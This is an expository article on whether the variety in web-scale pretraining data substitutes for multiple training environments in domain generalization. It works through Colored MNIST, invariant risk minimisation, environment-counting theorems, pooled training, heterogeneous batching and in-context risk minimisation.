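# Does the Diversity of Web-Scale Pretraining Data Substitute for Many Training Environments?

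## The claim and the requirement it is meant to meet

A machine-learning model learns to predict labels from examples by picking up any pattern in them that lowers its error. Some of these patterns hold wherever people collect data, but others hold only because of where, when and how people collected a particular dataset. A model that relies on the second kind can fail on data from elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the usual illustration. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network that minimises its training error may learn to classify green landscapes as cows and then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

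Domain generalization is the study of this failure. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines the standard problem as training on several datasets that pose the same task under different conditions, then predicting well under a condition that the training data did not include. According to theorems about this problem, a learner may need data from more distinct conditions than there are independent unreliable patterns in order to rule those patterns out. Few hand-built datasets come near that number. A corpus gathered from the whole web mixes the output of many sites, cameras and authors, so it may contain the required variety without anyone having sorted or labelled it. Even if it does, ordinary training may not use that variety.

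### Shape and colour

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small test case, Colored MNIST, that makes the definitions concrete. They gave each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits a binary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit can predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured every image red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set.

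Each of these three sets is an environment, meaning a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. Colour's relation to the label changes between environments, which makes it a spurious feature, and a model that relies on it can fail in a new environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) call such features "environmental" in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, because a feature that the label causes, as it causes colour here, is not spurious in the older, causal sense. Here, "spurious" means only that the feature's relation to the label varies between environments.

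Pooled training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, mixes all the data and minimises the average loss. In an equal mixture of the two training sets, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so colour is the better predictor. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network given only grayscale images scored 73.0% on the same test.

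The difference between 80% and 90% shows that colour is a spurious cue, and pooling hides that difference. An equal mixture of the two sets has exactly the same distribution as a single environment in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. A theorem in *ZIN* (2022) extends the point to learning without environment labels in general.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, keeps the environment labels. It divides the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it, and it solves

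$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The constraint does the work. Suppose $\Phi$ extracts colour alone. The best classifier in the first environment gives colour a weight, in log-odds, of $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$, and the best classifier in the second gives it $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.20$. No single $w$ is optimal in both, so $\Phi$ violates the constraint. If $\Phi$ extracts shape alone, the best weight is $\log 3\approx 1.10$ in both environments and the constraint holds. Since the exact problem nests one optimisation inside another, Arjovsky and colleagues trained an approximation, IRMv1, which adds to the loss a penalty on how far a fixed classifier is from optimal in each environment. It scored 66.9% on the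 test environment and only 70.8% in training, the price of giving up colour. The approximation is fragile, however: in experiments from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), IRMv1 fails on variants of the same task, most visibly where colour is the invariant feature and the digit is not.

### How many environments a learner needs

Two environments are enough to expose colour as spurious because colour is a single feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed the case of many spurious features. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the invariant features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu_c$ in every environment. The $d_s$ spurious features follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The learner is given a linear mixture of all the features, the environment each example came from, and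 unlimited examples from each environment, so only the number of environments, $E$, is limited.

If $E > d_s$, then outside degenerate cases every non-trivial linear predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint gives the spurious features zero weight. If $E \le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has strictly lower risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimises risk among the predictors that satisfy its constraint, so in this second case the best invariant predictor is not its optimum.

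Counting equations shows why the line falls where it does. Take a combination of the spurious features with coefficients $p$, a vector of length one. Its optimal weight is the same in every environment if

$$p^\top\mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad\text{for every } e,$$

with one constant $\tilde\mu$ throughout. Each environment contributes one linear equation. The unknowns are the $d_s$ entries of $p$ together with $\tilde\mu$, which makes $d_s+1$, and so the solutions form a space of dimension $d_s+1-E$. At $E=d_s$ a single deceptive combination survives. One more environment removes it.

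Two unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose the digits have a second spurious feature besides colour, the brightness of the image border, and both features have unit variance. In the first environment, the mean of colour is 1 times the label and the mean of brightness is 2 times the label; in the second, these multipliers are swapped. The mean of their sum is therefore 3 times the label in both environments, so comparing the two cannot reveal that the sum is spurious. Using the sum also lowers the loss, because it adds information about the label beyond what shape provides, but it fails badly wherever both relations reverse. A third training environment in which both multipliers are 1 reveals the problem, because the mean of the sum there is only 2 times the label. No other combination of the two features keeps the same relation to the label in all three environments.

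Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that when $E\le d_s$, the deceptive predictor can use only spurious features. It still satisfies the constraint and can beat the invariant predictor in every training environment where those features are informative enough. In their numerical examples, this remained possible until the number of environments approached the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones. They call the favourable case, $E>d_s$, "perhaps unlikely", since complex data such as images should have far more spurious dimensions than there are environments available.

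The counting argument also depends on linearity. For inputs that are a non-linear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on all but an exponentially small share of the training data, yet matches the pooled-training predictor almost everywhere in an environment far from the training ones. Avoiding this problem requires training environments that at least approximately cover the space of possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues observe that, with such coverage, pooled training should do as well as IRM. This is more encouraging for web data than the linear theorem, but it gives reason to expect success only near the training environments.

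A better training method can reduce the number of environments needed. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm's environment complexity as the number of environments it needs to recover an invariant predictor. The paper keeps the linear Gaussian model but adds an independent random part to the covariance of the spurious features in each environment. IRM and pooled training still need a number of environments linear in $d_s$. For pooled training with $d_s$ environments or fewer, there are cases in which any linear classifier that reaches a certain accuracy on all the training environments is wrong at least half the time once the spurious relations reverse. The paper's algorithm, iterative feature matching, needs only a number proportional to $\log d_s$, up to smaller factors.

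The algorithm needs fewer environments because it splits them into groups. In each round it takes a new group and finds the largest projection of the features whose covariance, given the label, is identical across the group. Invariant features always meet this condition. A spurious combination may meet it by chance in one group, but is unlikely to do so again in the next, which has its own random covariances. Each round can discard about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so a thousand dimensions take about ten rounds. On synthetic data with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions and between 3 and 15 environments, the algorithm had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared. However, it requires an environment label for every example, and nobody trains web-scale models this way. The linear bound on pooled training is the relevant one for those models, to the extent that a linear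 model applies to them at all.

### The claim about web data

The idea that varied data might substitute for IRM appears in the paper that introduced IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues end that paper with a dialogue in which a student says that training on pooled data can reach invariance when some available predictor has zero error in every environment, "although it would require data from lots of environments". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder to match web images with their captions. It makes a related argument that a model with no training on a given benchmark should not be able to exploit patterns peculiar to that benchmark. This argument gives no reason to expect the model to avoid exploiting patterns peculiar to the web.

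People take the stronger claim seriously because CLIP models did prove unusually robust, and because the experiments in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced that robustness mainly to the choice of training data. Set out as an argument, the claim needs four premises:

1. The web corpus contains many environments.
2. Those environments differ in the spurious features that matter.
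3. Ordinary pooled training exploits the differences.
4. The benefit reaches the behaviour we care about.

The premise that web data contains many environments is easy to accept, but the number of websites overstates how much they help. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of one dataset are not two environments, because both follow the same distribution. In the counting argument, an environment helps only if its equation is independent of the others. Ten thousand online shops that all photograph their goods against a white background would add hardly more than one such shop.

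The premise about differences therefore matters more. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes it precise in a linear Gaussian model where the label shifts the spurious features by an amount that depends on the environment. If the shift is the same in all environments, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. A sufficient condition for identifying them is that the differences between environments span every spurious direction. This takes at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. The paper also defines a separation parameter $\gamma$ for how much the spurious relations differ between environments. Under added regularity conditions, the number of samples needed per environment grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples it. In synthetic tests,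 raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the accuracy of feature selection from 20% to 100%, whereas using ten times as many samples increased it from 70% to 100%. A few very different environments can therefore help more than many similar ones, but even when $\gamma$ is large, the environments can differ very little along some spurious directions.

The premise about pooled training is the least secure of the four. When $E>d_s$, the guarantee covers predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint, and pooled training does not impose that constraint. Colored MNIST already has enough environments for IRM, yet pooled training on it still produces a predictor that relies on colour. Adding a hundred environments would not change this if colour still agreed with the label 85% of the time on average. The student's remark about zero error does not help here, because a quarter of the labels are flipped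 at random and shape alone cannot reach zero error.

In a large comparison, however, methods that use environment labels barely improved on pooled training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare pooled training with eight methods designed for domain generalization, including IRM, on seven datasets. No method beat the average accuracy of pooled training by more than one percentage point. On Colored MNIST, when they hid each environment in turn and chose settings without looking at it, IRM averaged 51.8% and pooled training 52.0%. These results are equally compatible with two explanations, that pooled training already extracts most of what the environments offer or that none of the nine methods extracts much.

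*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) attributes the robustness of pretrained language models to better generalisation from the minority of fine-tuning examples that contradict the dominant spurious pattern. More pretraining data strengthened this effect. If this explanation is right, pooled training can benefit from varied data without environment labels, provided the data contain such counterexamples. The models did not extrapolate to patterns absent from training.

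Developers usually train a pretrained model further for particular tasks before using it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that because so many applications share the same few models, the biases of those models spread to all of them. An advantage gained in pretraining might survive the further training, or the new data might restore the model's reliance on a spurious feature that pretraining had suppressed. Robust object recognition also differs from other kinds of robustness, such as robustness in the goal that a trained system pursues.

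### Three explanations of the same robustness

Suppose a web-trained model does well on a test that ordinary models fail. The four premises would explain its success, but so would at least two other accounts.

According to the invariance explanation, variation between sources made the model drop spurious features. In the running example, colour's relation to the label differs from source to source, so the weight on colour goes to zero. This would happen even if colour were a good predictor on average.

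On the averaging explanation, the biases of different sources partly cancel when pooled. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in half of the sources and 30% in the other half, the pooled rate is 55%, and the log-odds weight on colour falls to about 0.20, against 1.10 for shape. The model then follows shape on every image and is as accurate as an invariant model, but it still gives colour some weight. If there were six such features that varied independently across sources, they would together outweigh shape on a test set that reversed all of them at once.

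An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how easy it is to mistake averaging for invariance. When they raised the diversity of the environments in Colored MNIST from 0 to 0.8, the worst-group accuracy of pooled training rose from 54% to 76%. If 0.8 is the gap between how often colour agrees with the label in the two environments, the rate must be at most 20% in one and at least 80% in the other. An equal mix of the two then has a rate between 40% and 60%. Colour is nearly useless for predicting the label in that mix, so pooled training can learn to ignore it without comparing environments.

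The coverage explanation says that the training set already contained data like the test data. A model trained on sketches, for example, needs no special ability to generalise in order to recognise sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), the robustness of CLIP models on stylised images depended on which kinds of images were left in the training data, while their robustness on natural photographs barely changed. The presence of similar images may not be the full explanation. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely CLIP matched each test image with the text of its correct label before any fine-tuning. That score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in a large web dataset did. Accuracy was close to perfect for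 well-matched images and could be almost zero for badly matched ones. This finding is consistent with a version of the coverage explanation in which the training set must contain the relevant data and the model must have learned it well. It does not establish that version, because invariant features could also produce a good match.

These explanations predict different results on a domain absent from training. If invariance is correct, accuracy should hold up as long as the invariant feature is still visible. Silhouettes, for example, hide texture, so failing on them would not count against a model that had good reason to rely on texture. If averaging is correct, accuracy depends on the new domain's biases. It should fall only slightly if those biases resemble the pooled average or affect only a few weak features, but drop further if many of them reverse together. If coverage is correct,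 accuracy should fall towards the level of models without web pretraining, however varied the rest of the corpus is.

A bias shared by the whole web is less useful for distinguishing invariance, averaging and coverage. Imagine that in almost every online photograph of some animal, whatever the site or country, the animal stands on grass. The data then contain no variation from which to learn invariance, no opposing bias to average out the association, and no photographs of the animal elsewhere to provide coverage. All three explanations predict that the model will keep the bias and fail without the grass, so this failure would refute only the broad claim that web data removes spurious features in general. The predictions differ again if there are a few exceptions, such as one small group of sites that shows the animal indoors. Averaging predicts almost no change, because a handful of images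 hardly moves the pooled rate. Coverage predicts success on similar indoor pictures and continued failure on beaches. Only invariance predicts that the small group could stop the model from relying on grass altogether.

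## Theory: when varied data excludes a spurious feature

For a small group of sites showing the animal indoors to stop a model from relying on grass, the sites must differ from the rest of the web in a way that rules grass out, and the training procedure must respond to that difference. The first condition concerns only the data, and a large number of websites does not guarantee it.

### When another source is another environment

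Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, describe what a set of environments can establish by defining what it fails to exclude. Their invariance set contains every representation of the input for which knowing the environment adds nothing about the label:

$$\mathcal I_{\mathcal E}=\{\Phi(X):\ H[Y\mid\Phi(X)]=H[Y\mid\Phi(X),\mathcal E]\},$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label. Adding environments can only shrink this set. The set for the training environments therefore contains the set for all possible environments, usually with some spurious representations left over.

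Liu and colleagues prove that a new environment excludes nothing from the set if the label's relation to the set's most informative member, $\hat\Phi$, is the same there as in the old environments, that is, if $P^{new}(Y\mid\hat\Phi)=P^{e}(Y\mid\hat\Phi)$. A new site may therefore bring new cameras, languages and subjects and still leave the set unchanged. The site can exclude a feature only if the distribution of labels for a given output of $\hat\Phi$ is different there.

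Their toy example shows that site labels can also hide useful variation. Each photograph of a cat or dog has a background (grass or water) and a photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). In the first source, 90% of the cats are in water with Irma's signature and 10% are on grass with Eric's, while the dogs follow the opposite pattern. The second source is the same except that the signatures are swapped. Comparing the sources excludes the signature, because Irma's name mostly appears with cats in one and with dogs in the other. It does not exclude the background, because water means "cat" 90% of the time in both. Splitting each source into its 90% and 10% parts would exclude the background too, since water always means "cat" in one part and "dog" in the other. A large photo-hosting site may well be a similar mixture, with several environments under one address.

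Splitting the data more finely can do harm. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing a dataset by an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the learner is looking for. In Colored MNIST, for example, one could separate the images whose shape agrees with the label from those whose shape disagrees. Shape would then be always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so a method that keeps only invariant features would discard it. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds that if every text is its own environment, no environment has enough examples to show which relations are stable.

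Zheng and colleagues study classifiers that filter toxic output from language models, and they give platforms as an example of a useful way to split the data. If toxic comments on Reddit tend to contain grammatical errors while those on the *New York Times* site do not, comparing the two exposes grammar as a spurious cue. A classifier trained only on Reddit might pass toxic text that is grammatically correct, as a language model's output usually is. Experimenters often have to create such contrasts, which nobody arranges in a web crawl. For example, to test IRM on text classification, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) uses training sets built to vary the strength of the spurious relations.

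The variation that a crawl contains by accident may be limited, even across many websites. Suppose 1,000 websites differ in only one underlying respect, how professional their photographers are. Let $t$ run from 0 on the most amateur site to 1 on the most professional, and let two spurious features have means of $1+t$ and $2-t$ times the label, with the same variance on every site. The two extreme sites match the two environments in the earlier colour-and-brightness example, with means of (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the means for the other 998 lie on the line between them. The sum of the features has a mean of 3 times the label on every site, so comparing all 1,000 exposes the sum as spurious no better than comparing two.

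The same holds with any number of spurious features $d_s$. If the means are $\mu_e=a+t_e b$, the equation for a combination $p$ that looks stable becomes

$$p^\top a+t_e\,p^\top b=\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every site } e.$$

Two different values of $t_e$ force $p^\top b=0$ and $p^\top a=\tilde\mu$, and every further site only repeats these two equations. With 100 spurious features, the 1,000 sites leave a 99-dimensional space of solutions, as two sites would, so they count as only two environments under the theorems that count environments. In the two-feature case, adding one site off the line, with both means equal to 1, would exclude the spurious features, which the 998 sites beyond the first two cannot do.

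Zhou and colleagues have a measure that captures this. They add up the differences between environments in a matrix,

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top,$$

whose smallest eigenvalue is a measure of variation in the direction where the environments vary least. In the two-feature illustration every difference is a multiple of $(1,-1)$, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero, although each feature taken alone varies widely. Real sites would scatter around the line instead of lying exactly on it. The eigenvalue would then be positive but small, and a learner would need many examples per site to notice that the sum was not quite stable.

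Even if the environments vary in every direction, finding the invariant features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search finds the one invariant predictive direction from a manageable number of examples. Any efficient algorithm that did the same would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume is intractable. This worst-case result depends on that assumption, so it doesn't estimate the difficulty for photographs. But it means that proving the web contains enough information to identify the invariant features would not prove that training can find them.

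### What pooling does to the weights

Pooled training responds to the average relation between a feature and the label, and Colored MNIST is simple enough to work this out by hand. Shape and colour are independent of each other once the label is fixed, so the best predictor on the pooled data adds up their log-odds. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and has a weight of

$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx 1.10,\qquad\text{while colour has a weight of}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

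where $p$ is colour's average agreement with the label across the pool. When shape and colour point to different labels, the larger weight decides, so colour wins if $p$ exceeds 0.75. A model that follows colour in every conflict follows it on every image. In a test environment where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, its accuracy is therefore 10%, against 75% for a model that follows shape.

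The calculation does not use the number of environments. The table gives three imaginary corpora, each with 1,000 sources of equal size whose colour rates are spread evenly over a range.

| Range of colour's agreement across sources | Average $p$ | Weight on colour | Accuracy where colour agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 100% | 0.85 | 1.73 | 10% |
| 50% to 90% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 75% |
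| 0% to 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 75% |

With environment labels, any of these corpora would show that colour is spurious. Without labels, the first corpus produces the same failure as the original two environments. The second is a case of averaging, and the resulting model differs from an invariant one only in calibration, because it still puts some weight on colour. Where shape and colour agree, it assigns a probability of 87.5% to the label they share, but in the test environment that label is correct only 25% of the time. An invariant model would assign 75% to its answer on every image and be right on 75% of them.

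Changing the proportions of the sources moves $p$ only within the range the sources span, so no mixture of an 80% source and a 90% source averages below 80%. Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example with the same property. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The invariant rule is to predict $Y=X_1$. Least squares instead gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in an environment where $\sigma^2=10$ and 0.95 where $\sigma^2=20$. Pooling equal amounts of both gives 0.94, and adding a thousand environments with $\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20 would leave the weight between 0.91 and 0.95. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, under standard technical conditions, a solution that minimises the loss in the worst environment is a stationary point of some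 weighted average of the environments' losses, so it too keeps a large weight on $X_2$.

Pooling is much safer when labels are clean. If shape agreed with the label 99% of the time, its weight would be 4.60, and colour could outweigh shape when the two conflict only if it agreed with the label more than 99% of the time on average. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that image datasets labelled by people are close to this clean, because annotators work from the image itself and combining several annotators' judgements makes the label nearly deterministic. Web captions are less clean, because people caption what they think is worth mentioning, which may not include the animal in the picture. Pooling can still fail with clean labels, because the calculation assumes that training finds the best predictor on unlimited data. A network with more parameters than examples can fit its training set in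 many ways, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that such networks tend towards simple solutions and that spurious cues are often the simpler ones.

### One dataset, two possible invariant features

Could a cleverer algorithm find the invariant feature in the same pooled data? *ZIN* gives an example in which no algorithm can do so reliably. Half of the labels are 0 and half are 1, and shape and colour agree with them in these proportions:

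| Features that agree with the label | Share of the pooled data |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Pooling the two training environments of Colored MNIST produces this table. So does a second process, in which colour is the invariant feature and agrees with the label 85% of the time in every environment, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Both processes have average agreement rates of 75% for shape and 85% for colour. Each table entry is a product of these rates or their complements (for example, $0.75\times0.85=0.6375$), so the pooled data are identical. More examples would only make the estimates of the same four numbers more precise.

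The experiments in *ZIN* used both processes. CMNIST is the usual Colored MNIST, and MCOLOR is the version in which colour is the invariant feature. In each test environment, the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures (LfF) | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
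| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Pooled training on the invariant feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Pooled training had almost the same training accuracy on both datasets, 86.4% and 86.3%, as expected from identical distributions. It relied on colour both times, which was wrong on one dataset and correct on the other. EIIL first trains an ordinary model and uses it to infer the environments, then looks for features that are stable across them. It selected shape both times. LfF gives extra weight to examples that a first, biased model gets wrong, and it too did well on only one dataset. IRM was the only method in the comparison that did well on both without being given the correct feature.

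A theorem in *ZIN* generalises the example by showing that, for pooled data from processes of this kind, there is always another process with the same distribution but different invariant features. Pooled training can still succeed, as its 80.1% on MCOLOR shows, but only if an assumption in the architecture, the training method or the choice of data favours the right feature. Diverse data is therefore an incomplete explanation of a web-trained model's robustness, because it doesn't explain why the model preferred the invariant feature to another that would have fitted the pooled data equally well.

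In the method of Zheng and colleagues, a practitioner supplies the missing assumption by choosing a transformation that destroys the true relation between text and label but preserves a spurious one. If toxicity depends on word order, scrambling the words is such a transformation, and a classifier trained on scrambled comments can use only spurious cues. Grouping the original comments by this classifier's predictions then produces environments for invariant training. How well the method works depends on how accurate the assumption about word order is.

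### Batches from one source at a time

The order of the training data may supply information that the pooled distribution lacks. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the handwritten digits in MNIST came from many writers, and that its compilers shuffled them to give the training and test sets similar mixes. Shuffling discarded information about which patterns were stable across writers. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, prove that ordinary gradient descent can use such information if each batch of examples comes from a single environment.

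Their model is a problem called matrix sensing. Each input is a random matrix $X$, and the response is

$$y=\langle X,A^\star\rangle+\langle X,A^{(e)}\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products. The matrix $A^\star$ is the invariant signal, and $A^{(e)}$ is a spurious signal that changes with the environment without averaging out to zero. Both have low rank and they occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. In a two-layer network with quadratic activations, which is a special case of the model, they correspond to two separate groups of neurons. The learner fits $y=\langle X,UU^\top\rangle$ by minimising squared error, with no penalty for violating invariance, and starts with $U$ close to zero.

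Xu and colleagues compare HeteroSGD, which draws each batch from a single randomly chosen environment, with PooledSGD, which mixes environments within each batch. Under the theorem's conditions, HeteroSGD ends close to $A^\star$ with probability above 99%. In the comparison case they analyse, PooledSGD with large batches converges to $A^\star$ plus the average spurious signal. It is not close to $A^\star$ at any earlier point either, so stopping early would not help.

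The reason is that repeated multiplication by a fluctuating factor produces less growth than repeated multiplication by the factor's average. While the spurious component of $U$ is small, each step multiplies it by roughly $1+\eta s$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $s$ is the strength of the spurious signal in the current environment. The invariant signal has strength 1 in every environment. Suppose $\eta=0.1$ and two equally common environments have $s=-5$ and $s=7$. The average of $s$ is 1, so on pooled batches both components grow by 10% per step. On batches from one environment, the invariant component still grows by 10%, but the spurious one is multiplied by 0.5 in the first environment and 1.7 in the second. After one step in each, the spurious component is 0.85 of its original size, even though the average factor is 1.1, because a 70% rise does not make up for a halving. The effect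 disappears with smaller steps. At $\eta=0.01$ the factors are 0.95 and 1.07, their product is about 1.02, and the spurious component grows.

The theorem requires much more variation than this. Write $\Sigma^{(e)}_{ii}$ for the strength of the spurious signal in direction $i$ and environment $e$. Xu and colleagues assume that no strength exceeds $M_1$ in size and that

$$\min_i\ \frac{\operatorname{Var}_e[\Sigma^{(e)}_{ii}]}{1+|\mathbb E_e[\Sigma^{(e)}_{ii}]|}>M_2,$$

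so the variance must be large relative to the average. The step size has to lie between $24/M_2$, to make the oscillation strong enough, and $1/(64M_1)$, to keep it under control. Such a step size exists only if $M_2$ is more than 1,536 times $M_1$. Since the variance cannot exceed $M_1^2$, the spurious signal must in some environment be over 1,536 times as strong as the invariant one. These constants are probably very loose. In simulations where the spurious strength was either $1-M$ or $1+M$ and the step size was 0.05, training changed from learning both signals to learning only the invariant one at about $M=5$.

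Even with better constants, the spurious relation would still have to reverse in some environments. If $s$ is never negative, the factor $1+\eta s$ never falls below 1, and no sequence of environments can shrink a small spurious component. This requirement is stronger than IRM's. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label at different rates in the two training environments, and that difference is enough for IRM. But colour is helpful in both environments, so the analogy with matrix sensing gives no reason to expect one-environment batches to remove it.

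Training on shuffled web data does not meet the conditions for this result, although Xu and colleagues mention the internet corpora behind large language models as an example of heterogeneous data. They suggest that their result partly explains why special methods for learning invariance may be unnecessary in practice. A shuffled batch mixes many sources, which makes it a PooledSGD batch. In the illustration above, the strength $s$ has a standard deviation of 6 across environments. Its average over a batch of 10,000 examples from randomly chosen environments has a standard deviation of only 0.06, so the growth factor stays close to 1.1. Mixing even two examples per batch stops the shrinkage in this illustration, since the spurious component then typically grows by 0.7% per step.

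Very small batches don't solve the problem, because HeteroSGD also needs enough examples in each batch to measure the signal of its environment accurately. Xu and colleagues have no theorem for small pooled batches. In a simulation with batches of 80, the learner stayed far from both the invariant solution and the pooled one, which suggests instability more than invariance.

Some training arrangements are closer to HeteroSGD. Xu and colleagues see their result as relevant to federated learning, where each hospital or phone trains on its own data. A developer who stored a web crawl site by site and shuffled it only locally would also produce batches dominated by one source. But the theorem assumes a new environment is drawn at every step, so it does not cover a long stretch of training on one site followed by a long stretch on another. The spurious correlation would also still have to reverse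 sign between environments. In Zheng and colleagues' example, bad grammar goes with toxicity on Reddit and is unrelated to it in the newspaper's comments, so the correlation weakens but does not reverse.

### Context as a substitute for environment labels

Shuffling documents doesn't change the order of words within each document. When a language model predicts the next word, it has usually seen earlier text from the same source, and that text may reveal what kind of source it is. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) propose using this context in place of the environment labels that invariant learning otherwise relies on.

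Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), trains a transformer on sequences of examples from one environment at a time. The model predicts each label from the current input and the earlier inputs in the sequence, without seeing the earlier labels. At test time, its context consists of unlabelled examples from the new environment. Gupta and colleagues prove that the ideal ICRM predictor with no context is the same as the pooled one. If the model has enough context from a training environment, and that context identifies the environment's relevant properties, its loss falls to that of a predictor that knows the environment. The guarantee for new environments is narrower, because it assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution and that the new environment is closer to one of the training environments than to any training environment with its two labels swapped.

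The context can turn an unstable relation into a stable one. Gupta and colleagues consider a target

$$y=\alpha x_1+\beta\mu_2^e+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_2^e$ is the average of a second input $x_2$ in environment $e$. A house price might depend in this way on the size of the house and on the average income in the neighbourhood. A pooled linear model that sees only the size and the owner's own income uses the owner's income as a stand-in for the average. If the two inputs are correlated, this also distorts the weight on size. A model that can compute the neighbourhood's average from context can learn $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are the same everywhere. IRM reaches invariance by removing features, and here the model reaches it by adding one.

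In experiments, the benefit of context depended on the dataset. On handwritten characters with each writer as an environment, 25 unlabelled examples from a new writer raised ICRM's accuracy from 78.7% to 87.2%, while pooled training scored 79.3%. The same transformer without context scored 77.4%, so the architecture does not explain the gain. Gupta and colleagues also trained a version, ICRM-Mix, on contexts that mixed all the writers. It reached only 81.1%, which implies that most of the gain came from keeping each writer's examples together. On tumour images from several hospitals, ICRM scored about 91% against 68.6% for pooled training. But the improvement there did not come from information about the hospital, because ICRM-Mix did equally well and ICRM did slightly better with no test context at all.

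The main kinds of web-trained model differ in this respect. CLIP's image encoder processes one picture at a time, without other pictures from the same site as context for inferring the source. A language model processing a long document is closer to ICRM, unless its developers pack unrelated documents into one sequence, which makes the context more like that of ICRM-Mix.

A learner can use context to identify the environment and still rely on a spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, it could identify the environment from unlabelled images, because shape and colour agree in 65% of images in one training environment, 70% in the other and 30% in the test environment. If it knew that shape was 75% reliable everywhere, it could infer from the 30% that colour was now wrong nine times out of ten. It could then predict the opposite of what colour indicates and reach 90% accuracy, more than any invariant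 predictor can. But the two training environments give it no reason to learn this rule, since following colour is the best policy in both. Gupta and colleagues themselves warn that in-context learners may "zoom in" on harmful spurious correlations that predict well in particular environments.

To exclude a feature, a learner could instead use context to divide the data into environments and then penalise relations that change between them. The method in *ZIN* does this with side information $Z$, such as a date or a location. It searches for the division that makes the current features look least stable, while the model searches for features that remain stable under it. For the method to find the invariant features $X_v$, $Z$ must meet two conditions:

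- Once the invariant features are known, no grouping based on $Z$ may add information about the label, so $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every grouping $\rho$.
- For every spurious feature, some grouping based on $Z$ must make its relation to the label change.

Suitable side information can be nearly as good as environment labels. In a synthetic test where a spurious relation weakened halfway through a period, pooled training reached 57.3% worst-case accuracy. The *ZIN* method, given only the time of each example, reached 85.4%, and IRM with the true environments reached 85.5%. Because of the second condition, richer side information helps. When the task was to detect smiles in photographs and smiling was spuriously related to gender, one annotation unrelated to the task left worst-case accuracy at 47.6%, the same as pooled training. Seven annotations, none of them gender, raised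 it to 67.3%.

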